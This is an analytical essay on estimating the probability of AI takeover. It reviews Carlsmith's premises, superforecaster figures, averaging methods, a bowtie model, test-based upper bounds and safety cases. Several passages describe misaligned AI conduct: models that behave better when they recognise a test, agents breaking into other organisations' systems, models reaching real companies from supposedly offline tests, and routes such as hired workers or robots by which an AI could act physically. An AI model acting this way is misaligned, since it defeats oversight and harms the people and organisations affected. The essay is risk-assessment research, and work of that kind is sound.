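With the invented values *m* = 0.5, *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.1, *d* is 0.40, the same as Carlsmith's figure. If we learned that the AI could certainly get the work done, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 5% to 9%. If we learned that it certainly couldn't, the probability would fall to a little over 1%. On these numbers, the AI's ability to do the physical work greatly affects the probability of catastrophe, but people might still stop an AI that had robots, and they might not be safe from one without them.

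Physical barriers can also affect earlier steps. Carlsmith's third premise concerns how systems would behave in the circumstances they meet, which include physical limits. An AI that expected to fail might never try to gain power. If strong barriers halved the third, fourth and fifth figures, the product would fall to an eighth, or about 0.6%. Halving only the fifth would reduce the product by half.

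The estimate covers the years up to 2070, and today's robots are a poor guide to what an AI could do in 2050. Carlsmith expects that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time APS systems arrive.

### What the superforecasters put in

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the same six steps. Carlsmith reports their median answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and they are very different from his own. The table also gives the probability of getting as far as each step, which is the product of the figures up to that point.

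| Step | Carlsmith | Getting this far | Superforecasters | Getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

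They nearly agree on the probability that misaligned AI does over $1 trillion of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Most of their disagreement is about what would happen next, and they differ by a factor of eight on the fifth step.

Not all of that can be credited to the physical world. A superforecaster might give the fifth step 5% because AI would lack hands, or because a trillion dollars of damage would frighten governments into acting, and we can't tell which from the number. The rest of the gap comes mostly from the sixth step, which Carlsmith considers largely a question of ethics. Forecasting skill is of limited help in deciding whether a world run by AI would be terrible.

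When the superforecasters estimated the probability of all six steps directly, they gave 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for the individual steps. These figures needn't match, because the median answers to different questions can come from different people. But some individuals' overall estimates also exceeded the product of their own six figures. In the first round, one superforecaster's figures multiplied to about 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. Kokotajlo's multiplied to 44%, and his overall estimate was 65%. They may have been counting routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out, or may not have believed their own figures for the steps.

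The superforecasters also gave a 6% probability of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070, so their more optimistic estimate was partly due to its earlier deadline.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward their view, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much and he doubted how far their record on short-term questions applies to forecasts about 2070. Both reasons are fair, but someone who discounts every forecaster who disagrees will learn little from forecasters.

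### Why careful steps can give a bad answer

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct if each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, but people find it hard to imagine that those steps have happened. By Carlsmith's fifth step, misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Safeguards have therefore failed badly, which should make further failure seem more likely than it does today.

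An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world's defenses are weak, in which case each of three steps has a 90% chance of happening. Otherwise the defenses are strong and each step has a 10% chance. Looked at separately, every step has a 50% chance, and someone who treats them as independent gets

0.5³ = 12.5%.

The right answer is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%,

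almost three times as high.

People also hesitate to give extreme probabilities, which lowers the result more as the number of steps grows. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't get more than 11% for ten steps, whatever the steps are about.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can give a low or high estimate of catastrophe, depending on whether the steps lead to catastrophe or survival. If catastrophe requires six things to happen and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe is 26%, but if survival requires six such things, the probability of catastrophe is 74%. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith's steps are about avoiding catastrophe rather than reaching a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which may bias people toward low estimates. *A model-based approach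 to AI existential risk* reports that people who discussed a later software model agreed that Carlsmith's structure leans toward optimism, but didn't think the solution was simply to switch to one that leans toward pessimism.

The physical step involves both things an AI must have and tasks it could do in several ways. A self-sufficient AI would need electricity, cooling and chips, so one missing item could stop it. But it could get a box moved by a robot, a paid worker or someone it had deceived, so blocking one of these wouldn't be enough. If each had an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 66%. Estimates will tend to be too low if they list only the things an AI needs and too high if they list only its options.

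A chain leaves out every path that skips one of its steps, so Carlsmith treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and would add a percentage point or two. The estimate excludes misuse and cases where people hand control to AI that never sought it. He also tried a shorter version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is only weak confirmation, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

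### Does uncertainty make the risk smaller?

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates claimed that treating uncertainty properly reduces the estimate to 1.6%. Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey's steps were similar to Carlsmith's, but they started from the invention of AGI, had no deadline, and excluded cases in which somebody deliberately gave the AI a catastrophic task. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%.

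Bates then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 5,000 runs, each of which picked one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the answers together. A single low answer makes the product small, and the other answers can't raise it because none can exceed 1. About half the runs gave a result below 3%, and around 5% of runs gave 50% or more.

The simulation seems to put the risk at less than a tenth of what people thought because of the type of average it uses. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, pointed out that the ordinary average of the runs is 9.65%. Bates's 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. It is calculated by turning each probability *p* into odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplying the odds from all *n* runs, taking the *n*th root, and turning the result back into a probability. This method gives a lot of weight to runs that come out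 close to zero.

The 18.7% also came from geometric averages, which were higher than ordinary averages would have been. When a simulation picks the answers to each question independently, the average product equals the product of the average answers, apart from random noise, so random sampling can't lower the ordinary average.

The ordinary average of probability estimates is a better guide to action than the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose the chance of some event is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary average is 25%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If you could bet on 100 events like this, winning $80 each time the event happened and losing $20 each time it didn't, you would expect to win 25 bets and gain $500 overall. Someone who used the 9% figure would turn the bets down because they would expect to lose money.

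Another commenter objected that the risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the runs. If those runs stand for worlds we might live in, they alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, so the total can't be 1.6%.

Geometric averaging is a reasonable way to combine different people's forecasts of the same event, and Bates was working with survey answers. Bates's main point, that the spread matters more than any average, still stands despite the criticism. Bates compares this to buying a house in a neighborhood where some houses have faulty wiring, where knowing which electrician wired your house is much more useful than knowing the average fire risk.

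The most useful thing to find out about out-of-control AI was whether people could contain it. The self-described experts and the whole group differed most on the step from a powerful AI to the disempowerment of humanity, which the experts put at 75.9% and the whole group at 57.0%. Bates thinks this explains almost all of the difference between their results of 29.6% and 18.7%. That seems too strong, because using the experts' figure for this step in the whole group's calculation raises that group's result only to about 25%. The survey had no separate question about robots or human help, so we can't tell how much of the experts' pessimism is about physical action.

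### Threats, barriers and a bowtie

A risk assessment published as a preprint in June 2026 uses the bowtie diagram, a method from industrial safety. The diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, threats that could cause it on the left, and its consequences on the right. Lines connect the threats and consequences to the event, with barriers along each line. A fault tree calculates the probability of the event from the threats, and an event tree calculates the probabilities of the consequences.

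The event here is loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. The six threats are runaway self-improvement, power-seeking, deceptive alignment, a lasting lock-in of the wrong values, a disabled off switch, and misuse of an aligned AI as a weapon. Each has a starting probability, and each barrier has a probability of failing when people need it. For example, the model gives deceptive alignment a 20% chance of arising. The barriers are training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment methods that still work on stronger systems, with failure probabilities of 60%, 50% and 45%. This path therefore contributes

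0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%.

In 1,000 simulation runs that varied all the inputs, the probabilities of the six paths added up to a median of 12.8%, with 90% of the runs between 11.3% and 14.4%.

That range is far too narrow. It assumes that errors in the inputs are independent, so overestimates tend to cancel underestimates. The total would be about 4% with every input at the low end of the paper's own ranges, and about 30% with every input at the high end. Barriers can also fail together. If whatever defeated the alignment methods always defeated the other two barriers against deception, the deception path would contribute 9% instead of 2.7%.

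The result is most sensitive to the starting probabilities of the threats. Setting them all to their low values gives 8.2%, and setting them all to their high values gives 17.9%, while better or worse alignment methods move the result only between 11.5% and 14.1%. The starting probabilities are also among the hardest inputs to justify. The paper's notes attribute many inputs to works that don't contain them. For example, they attribute a figure of about 65% for resistance to shutdown to Carlsmith, but his two 65% figures are for whether APS systems become feasible and whether some do a trillion dollars of damage. Other inputs come from expert estimates of the overall risk, so the result's resemblance to expert estimates is expected and doesn't independently support it.

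Misuse of an aligned AI accounts for about 2.5 points of the total, which leaves roughly 10% for the threats closer to misalignment.

Physical action plays a small part in the model. It appears on the left side as hardware failsafes, with a 65% chance of failing, and limits on computing power, and on the right side as backup infrastructure and plans for shortages. The model leaves out whether the AI could find workers, build robots or keep its own power on. The barriers against human marginalization, disempowerment or extinction have failure probabilities of 70%, 65% and 50%, so the chance of losing control and then reaching one of those outcomes is about 3%. The 12.8% estimate is about four times higher because it covers only the loss of control.

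The paper also reports an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 once people have lost control, and concludes that the later barriers work well. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because the formula has already multiplied the severity by the chance of losing control. Without that multiplication, the expected severity is about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum of 10 because the model adds up the severities of consequences that could happen together.

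*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't impose costly restrictions based on speculative estimates, though it doesn't object to forecasting as academic work. The bowtie paper, which recommends binding treaties, illustrates the problem. There may be a strong case for such treaties, but the 12.8% figure adds very little to it.

### A chain without numbers

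Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately give no probability in their October 2026 analysis. They describe a chain that runs from a dangerous use or behavior of AI to real-world effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention, a civilization-scale catastrophe, and finally a failure to preserve or rebuild what matters. Each link needs its own evidence, so showing that an AI can break into a server doesn't establish the rest of the chain.

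Physical action enters the analysis through access, meaning which outside systems the AI can reach, and through the link from the AI's behavior to real-world effects. The analysis does not use a single multiplication for all AI risk because the factors matter differently on different paths. For example, an AI needs a lot of autonomy to take over by itself, but hardly any to help a person who is misusing it.

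This avoids the bowtie's false precision and is a good way to find missing steps in an argument. But a government can't use it to decide whether to spend its next billion dollars on DNA screening or on shutdown systems. That decision requires at least a rough estimate of how likely each link is.

### From 3.38% to 17.42% in a year

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum published an estimate of 3.38% in 2025 and raised it to 17.42% in 2026, after the year's incidents. The calculation starts from 11 claims, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that alignment is solvable. Any one of them, if true, would be a reason not to expect doom. The writer gives each claim a probability and calculates a 42.22% chance that all 11 are false, up from 37.5% a year earlier.

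The incidents gave the writer reasons both to raise and to lower this figure. AI agents broke into other organisations' systems even when they recognized that it was wrong, which made the writer less hopeful that intelligence brings moral goodness. But the incidents also drew attention to the danger while doing limited damage, which made the writer more optimistic that dangers would appear gradually enough for people to respond.

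The writer then averages this with the superforecasters' median from the 2026 LEAP survey, 0.88% by 2050, and gives the superforecasters 60% of the weight:

0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% ≈ 17.42%.

Most of the rise comes from the change in method. The 2025 version divided the writer's own figure by about 11, partly because AI developers and officials didn't seem alarmed. The same discount would have reduced this year's 42.22% to about 3.8%. The writer had some reason to drop part of the discount, since many developers have now said publicly that they are worried, but the rise doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI became in 2026.

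The result also depends on the type of average, since a geometric average of the odds with the same weights would give about 5% instead of 17%. The two inputs describe different events, too. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity, while the writer estimated the chance of doom.

One of the 11 claims is that "AI won't be a physical threat". The writer says this was never plausible and that the use of AI in warfare has made it less so. That use shows that software can get people killed, but because armies still supply the weapons, fuel and soldiers, it doesn't show that AI could take power from them. Because the writer treats the physical question as settled, the estimate omits the step on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most.

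## Why is it hard to put an upper limit on the risk?

Carlsmith's 5%, the superforecasters' 1% and the forum writer's 17.42% are all best guesses. An upper bound is a stronger claim, because it requires showing that the probability is no higher than a given figure. Someone whose best guess is 1% may be unable to show that the risk is below 20%.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses a six-sided die to illustrate the difference between a best guess and an upper limit. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable best guess for the chance of rolling a star is one in three, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. But all three hidden sides could have stars, so you can only show that the chance is no higher than four in six. Seeing another blank side would lower that limit to three in six.

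People have tried to reduce the upper limit on the probability of an AI takeover by testing AI systems, blocking physical routes to a takeover, arguing that a takeover couldn't work, and keeping AI away from machinery. All of these help, but none has produced a limit that both skeptics and worried people would have to accept.

### What a clean test result shows

Suppose an AI has the same unknown probability *p* of failing each of *n* independent tests. It passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were above about 3/*n*, this probability would be less than 5%, so a perfect score lets us say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*. For example, 1,000 tests without a failure support a limit of about 0.3%, while a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million.

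*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to public safety tests. A perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, supports an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of harmful responses. A model that did harm once in every 1,000 prompts would still get a perfect score 59% of the time. Many test prompts are also variations on each other. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a modest correlation within each family, they would be equivalent to about 150 independent prompts, and the limit would rise to roughly 2%.

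Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are useless. If a harm would appear in 1% of cases, a few hundred prompts that produce no harmful response are strong evidence that it is absent, and skilled human attackers can learn more from each attempt. Suppose a team of attackers succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts testing for a one-in-a-thousand harm. But the team has to know its success rate against dangerous models, which means practicing on one.

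Engineers ran into this problem long before there were language models. Civil aircraft are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. This is less excessive than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the standard would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that a computer program meets it. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and we started with no opinion about its reliability, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

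*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

To have an even chance of another billion hours without failure, we would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years. Testing many copies at once would help, but a repair can introduce a new fault, so the hours from before it count for less. AI companies change their models far more often, and more drastically, than anyone changes the software that flies an airliner.

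Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that cheap computers had made much longer simulated testing possible, and that the main doubt had shifted to whether the test setup could be trusted. They also noted that they had never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although people often quoted one. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can collect.

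### When the AI knows it is a test

These calculations hold only if tests are a fair sample of real use. Flight software doesn't behave better when it is being inspected, but an AI might. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of closed-source models, the newest model did best.

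That study measured only whether models can recognize tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes other evidence that they sometimes act on this recognition. Models that mention being tested often behave more safely. A model may also behave more safely because of what it learned about tests in training, even if it never mentions them. Evaluators who read a model's reasoning may therefore be unable to tell which of its good results to discount.

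Suppose an agent passes 3,000 tests in a row, so its developer reports a failure rate below 0.1%. But the agent recognized 99% of the tests as tests, and it always behaves well when it does so. Only the other 30 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and they support an upper limit of about 10%, a hundred times higher. In practice, the developer wouldn't know how many tests the agent had recognized, so it couldn't calculate the correct limit. An agent could also behave worse in tests than in real use because it thinks nothing is at stake.

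Even if an AI couldn't recognize tests, the limits on realistic testing that Uuk and colleagues described would remain. However many tests find no problem, they don't put an upper limit on the risk in situations they don't represent.

### Many ways out

Suppose an AI could act on the world by five routes: connected machinery, hired workers, laboratories, robots and weapons. Suppose also that people have a 95% chance of blocking each one. These figures are illustrations, and 95% is probably generous for hired workers. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one is open is

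1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

The defenders have to block all five routes, because the AI can use any one they miss. People tend to find the combined risk surprising because a 95% chance of blocking each route sounds safe.

Correlation makes this number smaller. If all five routes depended on the same monitoring system, and were open only when that system failed, they would all be open together 5% of the time and all closed the rest of the time. The chance of at least one open route would then be 5%. It can never be more than 25%, the sum of the five separate chances, no matter how the failures are related. So this is a real upper bound, provided that the 95% figures are right and the list of routes is complete. Unfortunately, nobody can show either of these things, and the sum leaves out a sixth route that nobody has thought of. (An open route is also not yet a takeover, so even 25% wouldn't be the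 probability of catastrophe.)

Correlation has the opposite effect, raising the risk, when safeguards stand one behind another on a single route, like the barriers in the bowtie model. If five safeguards each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is about one in 3 million if they fail independently, but 5% if the same weakness defeats them all. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this point about alignment research and compares seven alignment techniques across seven ways of failing to see how much their weaknesses overlap.

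Software engineers have evidence that this sort of overlap is common. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, so that one version could cover for another's mistakes. Combining the versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if they had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team, and a very capable AI might similarly be hard for every safeguard.

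Assuming independence is therefore close to the most cautious choice when counting alternative routes, and a very optimistic one when counting layers of defense.

### When the argument is wrong

A skeptic might try to avoid all this counting with a general argument, for instance that AI can't take over because it will need people to run the power stations. Suppose the argument is good and puts the risk at 0.1%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the full probability is

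P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

As an illustration, say we are 95% confident in the argument and think the risk is 20% if it is wrong. Then

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 ≈ 1.1%.

That is 11 times the argument's estimate, and over nine-tenths of the total comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Lowering the estimate from 0.1% to one in a billion would still leave a total of 1%.

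The 20% is a guess, so even 1.1% isn't an upper bound. If we assume nothing about the risk when the argument fails, it could be as high as 100%, which would bring the total to 5.1%. So an argument we hold with 95% confidence can't by itself support a limit below 5%, however small the number it produces.

A 5% chance of error does not seem too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. They also mention a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Many of those errors were presumably harmless, but arguments about machines nobody has built yet seem unlikely to be more reliable than published medical research.

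"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible errors in a risk estimate into three kinds, all of which apply here. The theory may be wrong (perhaps power doesn't require as much physical labor as we think), the model may leave something out (such as a way of getting that labor), or the arithmetic may be wrong. Rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal a way of getting labor that the model left out.

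For most estimates, an error in the argument could just as easily mean that the risk is lower as higher. But when an argument puts the risk at 0.1%, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher, so allowing for error nearly always raises the estimate. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Someone who has an argument for a 99% risk, is 80% confident in it and would otherwise put the risk at 20% should end up at about 83%.

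A second argument can lower the estimate a lot if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each support a risk of 0.1%, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%, and the total risk falls from 1.1% to about 0.15%. But arguments about AI are often less independent than they look. For example, the claims that AI won't be able to get robots and that it won't be able to maintain its own data centers would both fail if robotics advanced much faster than people expected.

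### Access that comes later

An assessment might correctly find that an AI is harmless because it cannot affect anything physical. That finding could become false if somebody later gives the AI a way to do so, even if the AI itself has not changed.

Much of what an AI agent can do depends on its tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available tools and used download figures to estimate how much people use them. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyze it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% by February 2026. Most of these tools do ordinary office and programming work, but some send money or steer drones. Much of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, so an assessor can't easily list what the agent might reach with them.

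People other than the developer often add the tools. Somebody published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own. AI is also speeding up the creation of tools. The share of new tool servers (the programs that supply the tools) written with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

As an illustration, suppose a model has 1,000 business customers, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance this year of connecting it to equipment that the safety assessment assumed it couldn't reach. If the customers act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

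1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The assessor could be right that each customer is very unlikely to do this and still be wrong about the model. An estimate covering ten years would also have to account for robots that don't exist yet.

This obstacle is easier to deal with than the others, because a developer could say that its assessment holds only for a certain list of tools and customers, and reassess the model whenever the list changes. This stops working once anyone can download the model, because the developer then has no way of knowing about the changes.

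### No limit doesn't mean a high risk

Even if nobody can show that the risk is below 10%, it would be a bad mistake to conclude that it is at least 10%, because not knowing enough to rule out a catastrophe doesn't make one happen.

Lohn has a good way to separate evidence from ignorance, which is to ask people how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe, how strong it is against, and how much they don't know. Someone whose best guess is 25% might mean that the evidence is 25% for and 75% against, with nothing unknown. Or they might mean that it is 0.1% for and 0.3% against, with the other 99.6% unknown. In the second case the evidence rules out almost nothing, so a catastrophe is 99.7% "plausible" in Lohn's technical sense, though it would be absurd to read that as a probability. A government might reasonably prepare for a disaster in the first case and pay for research in the second.

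The low estimates have no firmer support than the high ones. A skeptic could get a tiny number by extrapolating from the deaths that out-of-control AI has caused so far, but as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that number would describe current AI, not the future technology that people are worried about. Nor has anyone established a useful lower bound. The incidents of 2026 show that agents can break into companies, but not that the probability of a permanent takeover is at least 1%, or any other particular figure above zero.

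### Are the numbers useless for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster might justify such a number. One is to count similar events in the past, as car insurers do, but nothing similar has happened. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because physics is dependable and small impacts are common enough for us to estimate how often large ones should occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and politics. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgment, which they describe as a guess.

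They argue that a good track record doesn't make the guess reliable, because it is very little evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet reliably showing that the other forecaster was better would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring method, and around a trillion under another.

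They add that a democratic government owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, and that a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 10% is a weak explanation. They prefer policies that help across a range of possible risks and are worth having even if the risk is negligible.

This is a strong argument against treating 5% as a measurement, but a much weaker one for any particular policy. They also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader asked in the comments how they could know that if the risk is so uncertain, and why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. These are fair questions, because a government that leaves AI alone has also made a choice, and that choice makes sense only if the risk is low enough.

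*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against launching it had no large statistical trials to draw on either, but somebody still had to decide whether to launch. When people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with rough and disputed probabilities because they have nothing better. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stating probabilities lets others see who predicts AI progress accurately. That is true for forecasts of next year's progress, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept those.

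The unreliability of the estimates matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a precaution would halve its probability. If the precaution costs $1 billion, it pays for itself when the risk is above 0.2%, so someone who estimates 1% and someone who estimates 10% should both support it. If it costs $20 billion, the risk has to be above 4%, so only the person who estimates 10% should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in the second case, where a government would be spending a lot of money based on a number that nobody can defend.

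### Arguing that an AI isn't able to do it

Companies that release an AI need some way to argue that it is safe enough, even without a trustworthy estimate of the risk. One way is a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

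The simplest kind of safety argument for AI is an inability argument, which holds that the system couldn't cause the disaster even if it tried. A fully convincing one would supply the missing upper limit on the risk, whatever the AI wanted.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build a safety case for cyberattacks. The developer starts with the easiest ways the AI could do serious damage, such as helping an amateur find flaws in critical infrastructure. It then tests the AI on tasks that require the same skills, and argues that an AI that fails them couldn't do serious damage in those ways. Developers can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has seen before, so the template relies on watching for them after release. Goemans and colleagues deliberately avoid a numerical limit because they don't think anyone can yet reliably connect test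 results to one. A successful case therefore concludes that the AI poses "no unacceptable risk", rather than that the risk is below a figure such as 0.1%.

Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that a misaligned AI would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm, and that the model lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the company for publishing the argument but finds serious gaps in it. The case covered "internal deployment", but DeepMind didn't specify whether this meant one research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind also didn't specify what would make the case stop being valid, even though AI companies are working hard to build many of the abilities it described as missing.

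The reviewers also doubt that an AI would need much stealth to cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 faulty trading software cost Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. People noticed and fixed both faults, so the examples weaken the case for an upper limit on the risk of severe harm more than the case for one on the risk of permanent loss of control, which would probably require an AI to hide.

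Inability arguments also depend on the AI's abilities staying below some threshold, so *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that they will fail for sufficiently advanced systems. Developers would then have to argue that the AI could do the harm but reliably won't, and they would again face the problem that an AI may behave well because it knows it is being tested.

### When limited access makes the argument credible

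Restricting what an AI can reach can make an inability argument much stronger, if the restriction holds no matter how clever the AI is. For example, an AI might advise a small waterworks on how much chlorine to add. It gets its readings over a one-way link, displays its advice on a screen and has no other connection. The chlorine pump is too small to bring the water to a poisonous level, even at full power. An engineer can then calculate from the size of the pump and the flow of water that the AI can't poison the town with chlorine, whether it is a chatbot or a superintelligence.

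Strictly speaking, this combines two kinds of argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) reserves "inability" for systems that couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, and uses "control" when the safety comes from measures around the system. The pump makes the AI less able to do one thing in one place, which is enough to protect the people who drink the water, but it doesn't reduce the AI's abilities in general.

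The claim has to stay narrow to be credible. The AI could still advise the staff to add too little chlorine, so the engineer would need a separate argument about that, perhaps based on a test kit that the AI can't influence. Somebody also has to check that there is no other connection, since Anthropic's models reached real companies from tests that were supposed to be offline. The argument also no longer holds if the waterworks buys a bigger pump.

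Other uses of AI are harder to contain. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fictional company that makes robots to work beside people and wants an AI agent to write some of their software. Even if the company kept the agent away from every robot, the agent's code would still end up inside them. If the company withdrew the agent as soon as it found a problem, the code would remain in robots it had already shipped. The company therefore has to examine what the agent produces as well as what it can reach, and its checks on the agent's output are only as reliable as the people or programs doing them.

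Even a perfect safety case covers only one system in one place. Putting an upper limit on the probability that any AI takes over would require equally good arguments about every sufficiently capable system, including those running on strangers' computers and those not yet built.
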